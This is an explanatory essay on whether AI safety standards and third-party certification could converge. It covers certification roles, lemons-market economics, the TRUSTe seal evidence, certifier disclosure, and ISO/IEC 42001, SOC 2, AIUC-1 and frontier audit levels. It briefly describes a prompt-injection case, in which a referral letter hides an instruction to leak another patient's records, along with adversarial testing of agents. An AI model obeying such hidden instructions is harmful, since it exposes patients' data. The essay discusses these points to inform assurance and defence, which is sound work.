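# Could AI safety standards and third-party certification converge on one dominant standard?

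## What certification is and who takes part in it

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, an organisation or a person meets a standard, which is a written set of requirements. The independent body is an assessor, a general term that covers auditors, evaluators and certification bodies. Electrical appliances, organic farms and welders can all be certified. Certification exists for people who have to rely on something they cannot inspect themselves. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2012), the international rulebook for bodies that certify products, describes the value of certification as the confidence that a competent and impartial third party creates. Its list of interested parties includes the assessor's clients, those clients' customers, governments and the general public.

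AI systems fit this description well. A hospital that buys one gets a sales presentation, a price and perhaps a short trial, but does not see how the developer tested the system, what went wrong in the tests or what changed in the last update. An insurer pricing the hospital's liability sees even less, and a regulator often knows only what the developer has chosen to report. The developer knows far more, but its word alone is weak evidence because it has a commercial reason to call its product safe whether or not it is.

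In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This slightly overstates the case, since government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models, but it fairly describes what most buyers have to go on. Demand for better evidence is growing. According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the British trade association techUK, investors now ask for assurance evidence before investing, insurers weigh it when deciding on cover, and purchasing departments have begun to write AI governance into contracts.

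The largest developers have promised outside checks too. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord under which an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether each company's safety controls work (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In December they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance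 and would gain from stricter rules, but the omission is real, and most of the machinery of certification exists to fill such gaps.

### One certificate from start to finish

Pellworth, a fictional company, sells hospitals an AI system that drafts discharge letters. A hospital group has told Pellworth that it will buy only from certified suppliers.

Certification starts with a standard, which is often written by a committee of a standards organisation. The writers usually leave the checking to others. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, issues no certificates and sends companies to outside certification bodies. Before anyone can be checked against a standard, someone also has to decide what kinds of system it applies to, how much testing is enough and how often to repeat it. These rules make up a scheme, and the person or organisation that maintains them is the scheme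 owner. The scheme owner can be a government authority, a trade association or a certification body.

Pellworth then applies to an assessor, signs an agreement and pays a fee. To gather evidence, the assessor might read Pellworth's risk records, interview engineers, and run the system on a few hundred test cases to see how often a letter contains the wrong dose. How much it can find out depends on what Pellworth lets it see. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a range of access, from documents alone to the inner workings of the system. Assessors told the department that they often struggle to get what they need, because some clients want to protect trade secrets and others have never kept the relevant records in a usable form.

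The assessor then reviews the evidence and decides whether Pellworth has met the requirements. ISO/IEC 17065, the rulebook for product certification, treats evaluation, review and decision as separate steps. If the decision is favourable, Pellworth gets a certificate whose scope identifies the product, the scheme, and the standard with its publication date. The scope matters as much as the pass, because a children's ward learns nothing from a certificate that covers only English-language letters for adult patients. Desai makes the same point about AI audits, where customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system.

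After certification, Pellworth has to tell the assessor when it changes the product, and under many schemes the assessor also rechecks it at intervals, which is called surveillance. If Pellworth no longer meets the requirements, the assessor can suspend or withdraw the certificate. This process developed around products that change slowly. DSIT cites a survey on the Common Criteria, a long-established scheme for certifying the security of computer products, in which approval took six months to a year on average. A developer that replaces its model every few months would already have a new model on sale by the time such a certificate arrived.

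The hospital group may never have heard of the firm that issued the certificate, so it needs a way to judge whether that firm can be trusted. The usual solution is accreditation, in which an accreditation body examines the assessor and confirms that it is competent, impartial and consistent at a particular kind of work. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) does this. Assessors must meet their own standards, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) separates from the management standards that ordinary companies follow. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another under a worldwide arrangement, which Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) has run since 1 January 2026 in place of two older organisations. No higher body checks the accreditation bodies, and their authority comes from governments, contracts or simply the market's acceptance.

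Finally, the hospital signs the contract without having read the standard or the test results. It trusts that the standard sets the right requirements, that the assessor looked properly, that the accreditation body would have noticed if the assessor had not, and that Pellworth still sells what the assessor examined. If any one of these assumptions is wrong, the certificate can be worthless even if the others are right. According to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard for the field, the assurance a certificate gives does not by itself amount to a legal guarantee.

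### Who does the checking, and what they issue

That vocabulary, ISO/IEC 17000, sorts assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, Pellworth tests its own system. In a second-party assessment, or customer assessment, the hospital group has its own staff test the system before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user.

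Two details of these definitions matter for AI. First, if Pellworth hires a consultant to check its system, and the consultant acts on Pellworth's behalf and under its control, ISO/IEC still counts the work as first-party. An external auditor is therefore not automatically a third party, and the companies that signed the White House accord could each hire an outside firm on time without settling whether its work was first-party or third-party. Second, ISO/IEC groups regulators with customers, as second parties, because they act in the interest of users. Most writing on AI uses a looser definition, which calls an assessor third-party if it is neither the supplier nor the customer. This definition counts a government institute that tests a model as a third party, and it is more convenient for AI policy.

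ISO/IEC defines independence narrowly, as freedom from another's control, and defines impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome. An assessor that is free of Pellworth's control may still hope to keep it as a client, which could make the assessor less impartial.

The words for the work itself overlap in everyday use, and AI developers add meanings of their own.

- **Audit.** The assessor gathers relevant information and judges objectively how far something meets requirements. Someone must have set the requirements beforehand, or the assessor would not know what information to collect.
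- **Evaluation.** In ISO/IEC 17065 this means choosing what to examine and establishing the facts about it, up to the point where review begins. AI developers usually mean something narrower, a set of tests run on a model to find out, for instance, whether it will help with a cyberattack. Such tests need no standard behind them, and someone still has to judge whether the results are good enough.
- **Attestation.** For ISO/IEC this is the issuing of a statement that something has met the requirements, so an attestation is always a pass. Accountants use the word more widely, for a signed opinion on whether a client's claims or controls hold up, and the opinion can list exceptions. The wider sense suits AI better, because a good deal of AI auditing ends in findings with no pass or fail attached. The accountancy body ICAEW, in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*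 (2025), considers that the profession's general assurance standard, ISAE 3000, can already apply to AI, though it leaves open whether that standard is sufficient.
- **Certification.** This is a third party's formal statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard's requirements. If Pellworth issues the same statement about itself, the correct word is declaration, however handsome the document.
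- **Accreditation.** This is the equivalent statement about an assessor. Pellworth can hold a certificate, but it cannot be "accredited" for its letter-drafting system, although companies often use the word that way.

According to a table on the reference site StandardsPortal, a supplier may test and inspect its own goods, and a buyer may test them too, but only a third party may certify or accredit.

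### What a certificate can be about

Certificates can cover three different things, so a certified supplier does not necessarily sell a certified product, though Pellworth's hospital customers would probably assume that it does.

One kind of standard, called a management-system standard, covers how an organisation runs its processes. An assessor using it would ask whether Pellworth has named someone responsible for safety, keeps a record of risks, tests before each release and follows up complaints. Another kind covers how a product behaves. For this, the assessor would test the letter-drafting system itself against set requirements, such as a maximum rate of dosing errors. Pellworth could pass the first check with excellent procedures but fail the second because its system still gets doses wrong. A careless company could fail the first and pass the second if it has been lucky with its current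 version.

The third thing is the competence of a person or firm. An individual auditor can hold a professional certificate, and the equivalent for an assessment firm is accreditation. The ISO/IEC family has separate rulebooks for bodies that certify management systems (17021), products (17065) and persons (17024). ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to designing schemes, also has a separate annex for each.

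"AI certification" in a policy document can easily mean something other than the product certification a hospital has in mind. In Britain, for example, DSIT's roadmap compares three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying individual professionals, certifying the procedures assessors use (such as a method for auditing bias), and accrediting assessment firms. It favours starting with professionals because it considers the market too young for the other two. All three concern the people who do the checking, and the department left certification of AI products out of scope, so even if the plan succeeded completely, no AI system would be certified as a result. That may be a sensible order, since competent assessors have to exist before anyone can rely on what they say about products.

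### One standard or one assessor

Whether AI safety will converge on a single standard and whether it will converge on a single assessor are separate questions. People confuse them because a certificate usually names both the standard and the assessor.

Many assessors can use the same standard. In September 2025 UKAS reported that seven certification bodies, including Desai's firm, Schellman, were close to accreditation for certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI. Another twelve were working through their applications. If every AI company adopted the standard, all nineteen would still be competing for clients. One assessor can also work with several standards. BSI, the British Standards Institution, has an arm among the seven and also sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, which draws on a different technical standard for measuring bias.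 A government inspectorate that checks everyone against its own rulebook would combine one standard with one assessor.

How a company can seek an easy pass depends on whether it can choose its standard, its assessor or both. If there are rival standards, Pellworth can pick the least demanding one. Convergence on one standard would remove that option, but if there were still rival assessors, Pellworth could look for the one that interprets the standard most generously. If there were one assessor and several standards, it could choose only the standard.

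Two assessors may certify against the same standard under different schemes, one requiring extensive testing and the other a review of documents. Both certificates would name the same standard, so a buyer who looked no further would assume they were equivalent. Agreeing on a standard is therefore a weaker form of convergence than also agreeing on how to check compliance with it.

### When a standard counts as dominant

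A standard is dominant if most of the market uses it, if it has legal force, or both.

Market share is only meaningful between standards that do the same job. A management-system standard doesn't compete with a test of product behaviour, just as a driving licence doesn't compete with a vehicle inspection, so both could dominate their own fields. Market share also depends on which companies are counted. Thousands of companies build AI into their products, but very few are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. Only six companies signed the White House accord. In a group that small, decisions by two or three companies could give a standard most of the frontier market or take it away, whatever the thousands of others did.

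A standard can have legal force because a law requires companies to meet it, or because the law treats companies that meet it as having met the law's own requirements. Legal force applies only in the lawmaker's jurisdiction, so a standard can be dominant in one country and almost unknown in the next. A standard can also gain a large market share without legal force if customers insist on it, and one with legal force may have few users in its first years.

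The White House accord has so far produced neither kind of dominance. Mascellino reports that its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until either happens, an auditor hired in December 2026 will probably have to use whatever criteria it and its client can agree on.

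## How a certificate can justify trust

The hospital group that buys Pellworth's system cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, so without certification it has no reason to pay more for a safe one. Economists call this a market for lemons. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains the problem with used cars. Owners learn over time whether their car is good or a lemon, but buyers can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

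In Akerlof's example, this continues until no cars are sold. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at 1.5 times that, so every sale could benefit both sides. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars of quality 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to buyers, so they refuse to pay 1. A lower price doesn't help, because the average quality on offer is always half the price, which makes a car worth only three quarters of the price to buyers.

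A certificate can stop this if buyers believe it. If an assessor could measure quality perfectly, the owner of the best car could prove its worth and charge for it. The owner of the second-best car would then want a certificate too, so that buyers don't mistake the car for a worse one, and so on down the scale. Eventually, a buyer who sees no certificate could infer that the seller probably has something to hide, as Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out for certification that sellers pay for.

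Akerlof lists other remedies, including guarantees and brand names, but these work best when buyers eventually find out that they bought something bad, and buyers of AI may not. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "credence" attributes, which outsiders can detect only over many observations, from "Potemkin" attributes, which outsiders cannot detect at all. A rare dosing error in Pellworth's letters is a credence attribute, while how thoroughly Pellworth tested the system before release is a Potemkin attribute. A hospital could use the system for years and learn little about either.

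Erlei, Cau and colleagues tested how people behave in a small AI market of this sort in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026). They gave 330 participants thirty yes-or-no judgements each, such as whether a skin image showed cancer, and let them hand any judgement to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, or lemons, 15%. Some participants could see an accuracy badge, which all the good systems and a third of the lemons had. With six lemons in the pool, a badge raises the chance that a system is good from 40% to 67%. The badges improved people's choices enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons, but people did not delegate more often. Even participants who could identify the good systems with certainty gave them only about 58% of the judgements. Labels may therefore help buyers choose between AI systems without persuading reluctant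 buyers to use one. The experiment had fixed prices and no real sellers, so it could not show whether lemons drive good AI systems off the market.

### What a pass is worth

Real assessors make mistakes, and the value of a certificate depends on how many. Suppose that 60% of AI systems are safe, that every developer applies, and that the assessor passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 applicants, 57 safe systems and 8 unsafe ones get certificates, so a certified system is safe with probability 57/65, or 88%. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

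P(safe | certified) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

P(safe) is the share of applicants that are safe, and the vertical bar means "given that". The table shows what happens when the assessor becomes more lenient, and when the mix of applicants then gets worse too.

| | Safe applicants | Safe systems passed | Unsafe systems passed | Certified systems that are safe |
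|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict assessor | 60% | 95% | 20% | 88% |
| Lenient assessor | 60% | 95% | 60% | 70% |
| Lenient assessor, worse applicants | 40% | 95% | 60% | 51% |

In the bottom row, a buyer would do better to ignore the certificates and pick a system at random from the whole market, where the share of safe systems is still 60%. The lenient assessor does help somewhat, since 40% of applicants are safe, compared with 51% of the systems it certifies. But unsafe systems were more likely to apply. If the market has 200 systems and half of them apply, the applicants include only 40 of the 120 safe systems but 60 of the 80 unsafe ones. After the assessment, 65% of the uncertified systems are safe.

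A certificate is credible only if unsafe products fail often enough and developers of safe ones find it worthwhile to apply. The share of products certified, which is the application rate multiplied by the pass rate, must be higher for safe products than for unsafe ones. In the bottom row, 32% of safe systems are certified (a third are submitted and 95% of those pass), compared with 45% of unsafe ones (three quarters are submitted and 60% of those pass).

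Strictness also affects who applies. Suppose applying costs £50,000 in fees and staff time, and a certificate would bring a developer £100,000 in extra profit before that cost. The developer of a safe system has a 95% chance of passing and expects to gain £45,000. The developer of an unsafe system expects to lose £30,000 if its chance of passing is 20%, so it does not apply, but it expects to gain £10,000 if its chance is 60%. A lenient assessor therefore attracts more unsafe applicants and passes a larger share of them. A safe developer that buyers already trust might gain only £40,000 from a certificate, which is less than the cost of applying, so it would not apply.

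Cihon and colleagues conclude from their review of management research that assessments should not be onerous, since applicants who would pass may otherwise decline to take part, and that failing should leave applicants substantially worse off. These aims can conflict, because a thorough examination is usually burdensome.

### The TRUSTe seals

Website seals in the 2000s seem to have been close to the bottom row of the table. TRUSTe was the best-known organisation certifying that websites followed a set of privacy rules, and companies such as Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

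Edelman measured the trustworthiness of about half a million of the web's most popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites automatically. The software entered a fresh email address in each web form and counted the messages that came back. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered, scanned them for spyware, and looked for scams and excessive pop-ups. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 sites without one. The seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and also among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

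In the same data, about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the seal, against 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones. Edelman could not see who had applied. But if good and bad sites had applied at the same rate, TRUSTe would have had to pass the bad ones more than twice as often as the good ones, which is hard to believe even of a careless assessor. More likely, bad sites applied more often, as in the example, because a seal was valuable to them and easy to get, since TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices.

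Edelman's findings call for some caution because he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and because SiteAdvisor also tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover, such as how many emails a site sent. A site could therefore follow the rules and still count as untrustworthy. The fault may lie partly in the standard rather than the checking, although this makes little difference to a visitor who took the seal as a general sign of safety. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. But a refusal rate doesn't show whether the refused sites were the bad ones. For example, the assessor in the bottom row of the table issues misleading certificates even though it refuses 26% of applicants.

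The rival BBBOnLine seal had stricter entry requirements and did better, with only 3 untrustworthy sites among its 287 in the sample. With numbers that small, the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. The seal also failed to dominate the market. It built up a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates by the time of the study, and later stopped accepting new applicants.

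### How little a monopoly assessor may reveal

An assessor that makes no mistakes can still leave buyers almost as ignorant as before. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied an assessor that learns what sellers know and chooses how much to tell buyers. In some markets, an assessor with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

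Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, describe a simple form of the mechanism. For example, suppose that the value of AI systems to a buyer is spread evenly between £0 and £100, and that each developer knows the value of its own system. The only assessor sells, for just under £50, a certificate that shows only that the developer bought it. Buyers would assume that a system without one is worthless, so every developer pays, every system sells for the average value of £50, and the assessor keeps almost all the money. Even the developer of a £90 system accepts this terrible deal, because it would get nothing without a certificate.

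The assessor has no reason to be more informative. If it published each system's exact value for a flat fee of £50, developers with systems worth less than that would not pay, and its income per system on the market would drop to £25. No other flat fee for publishing exact values would earn more. A vague certificate earns more because weak products benefit from being grouped with strong ones. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that an assessor could make just as much money while revealing everything if its fee depended on the result. Regulators dislike such fees because they can reward an assessor for giving a product a better result than it deserves.

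Competition can break this arrangement. A rival could offer to certify the exact value of the best systems, and their developers would leave the pool. The average value of the remaining systems would fall, giving the next-best developers a reason to leave too. Lizzeri found that competition between assessors can lead to full revelation, but *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) cites other models in which competition makes matters worse by letting sellers shop around for a certifier.

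In Lizzeri's argument, competing certifiers can each decide what to disclose. The nineteen certification bodies accredited or seeking accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in Britain could not compete on disclosure if they all issued only a pass against that standard. If AI safety converged on one standard, it would therefore matter a good deal whether the scheme let assessors publish more than a pass.

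How far these results apply to AI depends on their assumptions. Lizzeri's model assumes that sellers know exactly how good their products are. AI developers often don't, and much of an assessor's value lies in finding faults that the developer missed. When Celik and Strausz changed this assumption, a monopoly assessor revealed everything that sellers already knew but limited new testing, and in some cases did none, even though testing cost it nothing. Informative tests on weak products tempt sellers of strong products to pose as weak, because they expect to do well on the tests, and the assessor has to leave them more profit to prevent this. This result is arguably more worrying for AI than Lizzeri's.

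Lizzeri also treats quality as fixed, whereas a developer can decide how much to spend on safety. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets sellers choose their quality and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The assessor gives sellers a reason to improve, although quality stays lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

The example assumes that buyers treat an uncertified product as the worst on the market, and of its assumptions this one fits AI least well at present. Most AI systems sell without a certificate, so no AI assessor has the power of the one in the example. A law that required certification and gave the work to a single assessor could create that power, because a developer without a certificate could sell nothing. Lawmakers could limit the damage by setting the fee and deciding what the assessor must publish.

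### What gives a certificate force after it is issued

A certificate describes a product on the day of the assessment. Suppose that within a year, updates make one in ten of the safe certified systems unsafe. If nobody rechecks them, the share of certified systems that are safe falls from the 88% in the first row of the table to 79%. Cihon and colleagues recommend continuous reassessment for this reason, but reassessment achieves little unless the assessor is willing to withdraw certificates. According to Edelman, TRUSTe, which certified websites, revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a certified site to change anything.

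Liability would give an assessor a financial reason to act. At the time of Edelman's study, TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman suggests that such organisations could be liable for their most egregious errors if they fall short of a reasonable standard of care. Liability would probably also raise fees and slow assessments, which could deter some of the safe applicants that a scheme needs.

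Reputation is a weaker check than it sounds because it changes slowly. TRUSTe's early members were reputable, and Edelman suggests that users who were slow to notice a decline kept trusting the seal as worse sites joined. The untrustworthy share of its members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour. An assessor can also profit from a reputation for leniency. Dranove and Jin note that American smog inspectors may win business this way, and that many local motor vehicle departments test them anonymously as a result.

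Public reports would let outsiders notice problems sooner. Edelman proposes that regulators publish complaints about certified sites, much as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. Assessors could also publish their test results, but *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) notes that pass-or-fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, typically keep exact results confidential. The paper contrasts America's voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that an appliance met a threshold, with its compulsory EnergyGuide label, which gives the appliance's energy use. If Pellworth's assessor had to publish the rate of dosing errors it found, the hospital could compare that rate with its own doctors' error rate.

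## What today's AI certificates and audits examine

If the hospital group asked Pellworth to prove that its letter-drafting system was safe, Pellworth could offer several different documents. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would cover how the company manages AI, a SOC 2 report would cover its security controls, and an AIUC-1 certificate would cover the letter-drafting system itself. If Pellworth had built the system on a frontier developer's general model, that developer might also have undergone a frontier audit.

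### ISO/IEC 42001: the company's procedures

According to DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a page by one of the large certification bodies, ISO/IEC 42001 is the first international management-system standard for AI that offers certification. It applies to companies of any size that develop, sell or use AI. Its requirements are in seven clauses, numbered 4 to 10, which follow the same outline as ISO's other management-system standards:

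- **Clause 4 (context).** The company works out whom its AI affects and which of its activities the management system will cover.
- **Clause 5 (leadership).** Senior managers adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for it.
- **Clause 6 (planning).** The company assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, sets objectives and chooses controls.
- **Clause 7 (support).** It provides the staff, training and record-keeping that the plans need.
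- **Clause 8 (operation).** It carries out the plans and repeats the risk assessments when things change.
- **Clause 9 (performance evaluation).** It measures the results, audits itself and reports to senior managers.
- **Clause 10 (improvement).** It corrects what went wrong.

An annex lists 38 specific measures, called controls, such as recording where training data came from, telling users about a system's limits and agreeing with suppliers who is responsible for what. A company can leave out a control but must justify doing so.

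NSAI, Ireland's national standards authority, certifies companies in two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. startiso's *Module 5*, part of an online course on ISO 42001, lists what they ask for, including the AI policy, the risk register, the procedures for developing and retiring systems, the plan for handling incidents and the past year's internal audit reports. In stage 2, they check whether people follow these documents. The stages are typically 4 to 12 weeks apart, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, and the company may have to repeat stage 1 if the gap exceeds six months.

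Suppose Pellworth's risk register lists wrong doses as a risk, and the control is that a pharmacist reads 200 sample letters before each release. In stage 1, the auditor would read the procedure. In stage 2, the auditor might pick three releases, ask for the pharmacist's notes on each and interview the pharmacist. If the notes for one release were missing, Pellworth would have to explain the lapse and correct it. The auditor would not normally run any letters through the system.

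NSAI bases the length of an audit on the number of people who work on the company's AI, then adjusts it for factors such as system complexity, sensitive uses and reliance on other suppliers. After certification, its auditors typically return once a year for surveillance, and the company goes through recertification every three years. An independent guide, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), says each surveillance visit covers about a third of the management system. If the two visits before recertification covered different thirds, the auditors would not look at the remaining third again until recertification.

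The certificate's main limitation is that the standard sets no maximum error rate. Pellworth chooses its own objectives, so it could aim for one wrong dose in 1,000 letters while a competitor aimed for one in 100,000. If both measured their errors and acted on the results, both could pass. The certificate is still useful as evidence that Pellworth records its failures, which makes the company more likely to correct them. But the hospital would have to ask Pellworth what its target was and whether the company had met it.

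### ISO/IEC 42006: rules for the certification bodies

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets rules for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for certifying management systems, because auditors who know how to check a factory's quality records may know little about AI. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess certifiers.

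The final ISO/IEC draft requires a certification body to define what its auditors, and the people who plan audits and decide on certificates, must know about AI methods, the relevant law and the client's industry. No single auditor needs all this knowledge, as long as the team has it between them. For Pellworth, the team would probably need someone who understands language models and someone who understands hospitals.

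The draft also bars a certification body from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out their internal audits, even under another name. The body may teach public courses and point out weaknesses during an audit, as long as it doesn't recommend specific solutions. It may also check beforehand whether a client is ready. This last exception could be hard to police. DNV suggests companies consider having their certification body do a gap analysis, so they can find and correct problems before the official audit.

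Certification bodies must also have insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. The draft limits the cover to damage from breaches of a client's organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001 and excludes product liability.

These rules should make certificates from different bodies more comparable. ISO/IEC also notes that an AI product certification scheme could accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, which would avoid checking the same things twice.

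### SOC 2: security controls over a period

SOC 2 is older than either of the AI certificates and has no requirements specific to AI. It is an attestation, in which an accounting firm examines the controls of a company that provides a service to other companies against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and signs an opinion. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its data processing.

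In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, which Fini, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, puts at 6 to 12 months. Pellworth might state, for example, that it cancels departing employees' access to patient data within a day. The auditor could pick ten people who left during the period and compare the dates they left with the dates their access ended. If two had kept their access for a week, the auditor would list this as an exception in the report and decide whether it was serious enough to affect the overall opinion.

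Customers usually receive the full report in confidence, so the hospital could read about the two leavers even if the opinion was favourable. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not include this kind of detail.

Pellworth's system could have a clean SOC 2 report and still invent a dose. It could also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in text it reads, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a referral letter could contain a hidden instruction to copy another patient's records into the reply. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover the risks specific to AI agents.

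### AIUC-1: tests of a particular agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to cover those risks. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, says it is meant to be a "SOC 2 for AI agents". An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as issuing a refund or changing a database, as well as producing text. Pellworth's system might qualify if it looks up patient records and files the finished letters. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 does not define "agent", so Pellworth would decide which of its systems count as agents and which of those to submit.

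AIUC attached the July 2026 edition of the standard to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. That edition has 51 requirements in six areas. Fifteen concern accountability, including plans for failures, approval of changes and activity logs. Twelve concern safety, mainly harmful or off-topic output, and ten concern security, such as detecting attacks and limiting what the agent can do. Eight cover data and privacy, such as keeping each customer's data separate. Four cover reliability, including invented answers and the agent's use of tools. The remaining two, listed under society, cover misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

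Some requirements are optional, including flagging high-risk output for human review and letting users intervene while the agent is working. Two agents with the same certificate may therefore differ on both.

AIUC illustrates its audit evidence with the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The company seeking certification would show the auditor the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, its transaction limits and the records of its actions. A tester would then try to make the agent break those rules. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might ask for similar records but would not normally run such a test.

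Six of the requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The tests cover resistance to attack, harmful output, output outside the agent's purpose, invented facts, misuse of tools, and any other serious risks the company has identified. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, counts more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios. Even that many tests can't rule out rare failures. If an agent passed all of 5,000 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.06% (3 ÷ 5,000, a standard approximation at 95% confidence), or 600 failures in a million uses. Attackers also don't choose their methods at random, and they may find one the testers didn't try.

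According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), AIUC compares a company's documents and safeguards with the standard, helps the company close any gaps and runs the technical tests. Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC authorised, then judges the evidence. The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, adds that auditors review the code, settings and logs of the live system. The auditor sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. BSI also does these audits, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, so clients can choose their auditor but not who tests the system or issues the certificate.

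ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising their own clients in this way. AIUC also sells insurance for the agents it certifies, which gives it a further conflict of interest. It accredits the auditors itself, with no outside accreditation body to vouch for them.

The certificate lasts 12 months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, and the company must continue the quarterly tests. These tests are much more frequent than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, but Pellworth could still replace the underlying model the day after one. AIUC counts a new model, new instructions or new tools as a material change, which should lead a customer to reassess the affected parts of the system. It also acknowledges that certification does not guarantee safety.

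The published requirements for outside tests set no maximum failure rate. The company mainly has to arrange the tests, record the results and track the repairs, so the hospital would want to see how often Pellworth's system failed and what Pellworth did about it. It would also want to check which risks the tests covered. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. For example, the two on misuse allow a company to "implement or document" its guardrails. An agent could therefore undergo rigorous testing for invented facts and almost none for helping with a cyberattack.

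### Frontier audits and the four AI Assurance Levels

Pellworth can limit what its own system does, but it has little influence over the company that trained the underlying model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of such companies. An outside auditor with access to confidential information would verify a frontier developer's safety and security claims and compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

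These audits can vary widely in depth, so the proposal assigns them AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much confidence they justify.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Limited, because the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
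| AAL-2 | Months | Part of the systems' inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Moderate, because the auditor gathers most of the evidence directly | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas the auditor did not sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal communications, with authority to examine anything | High | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
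| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very high, even if the company is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

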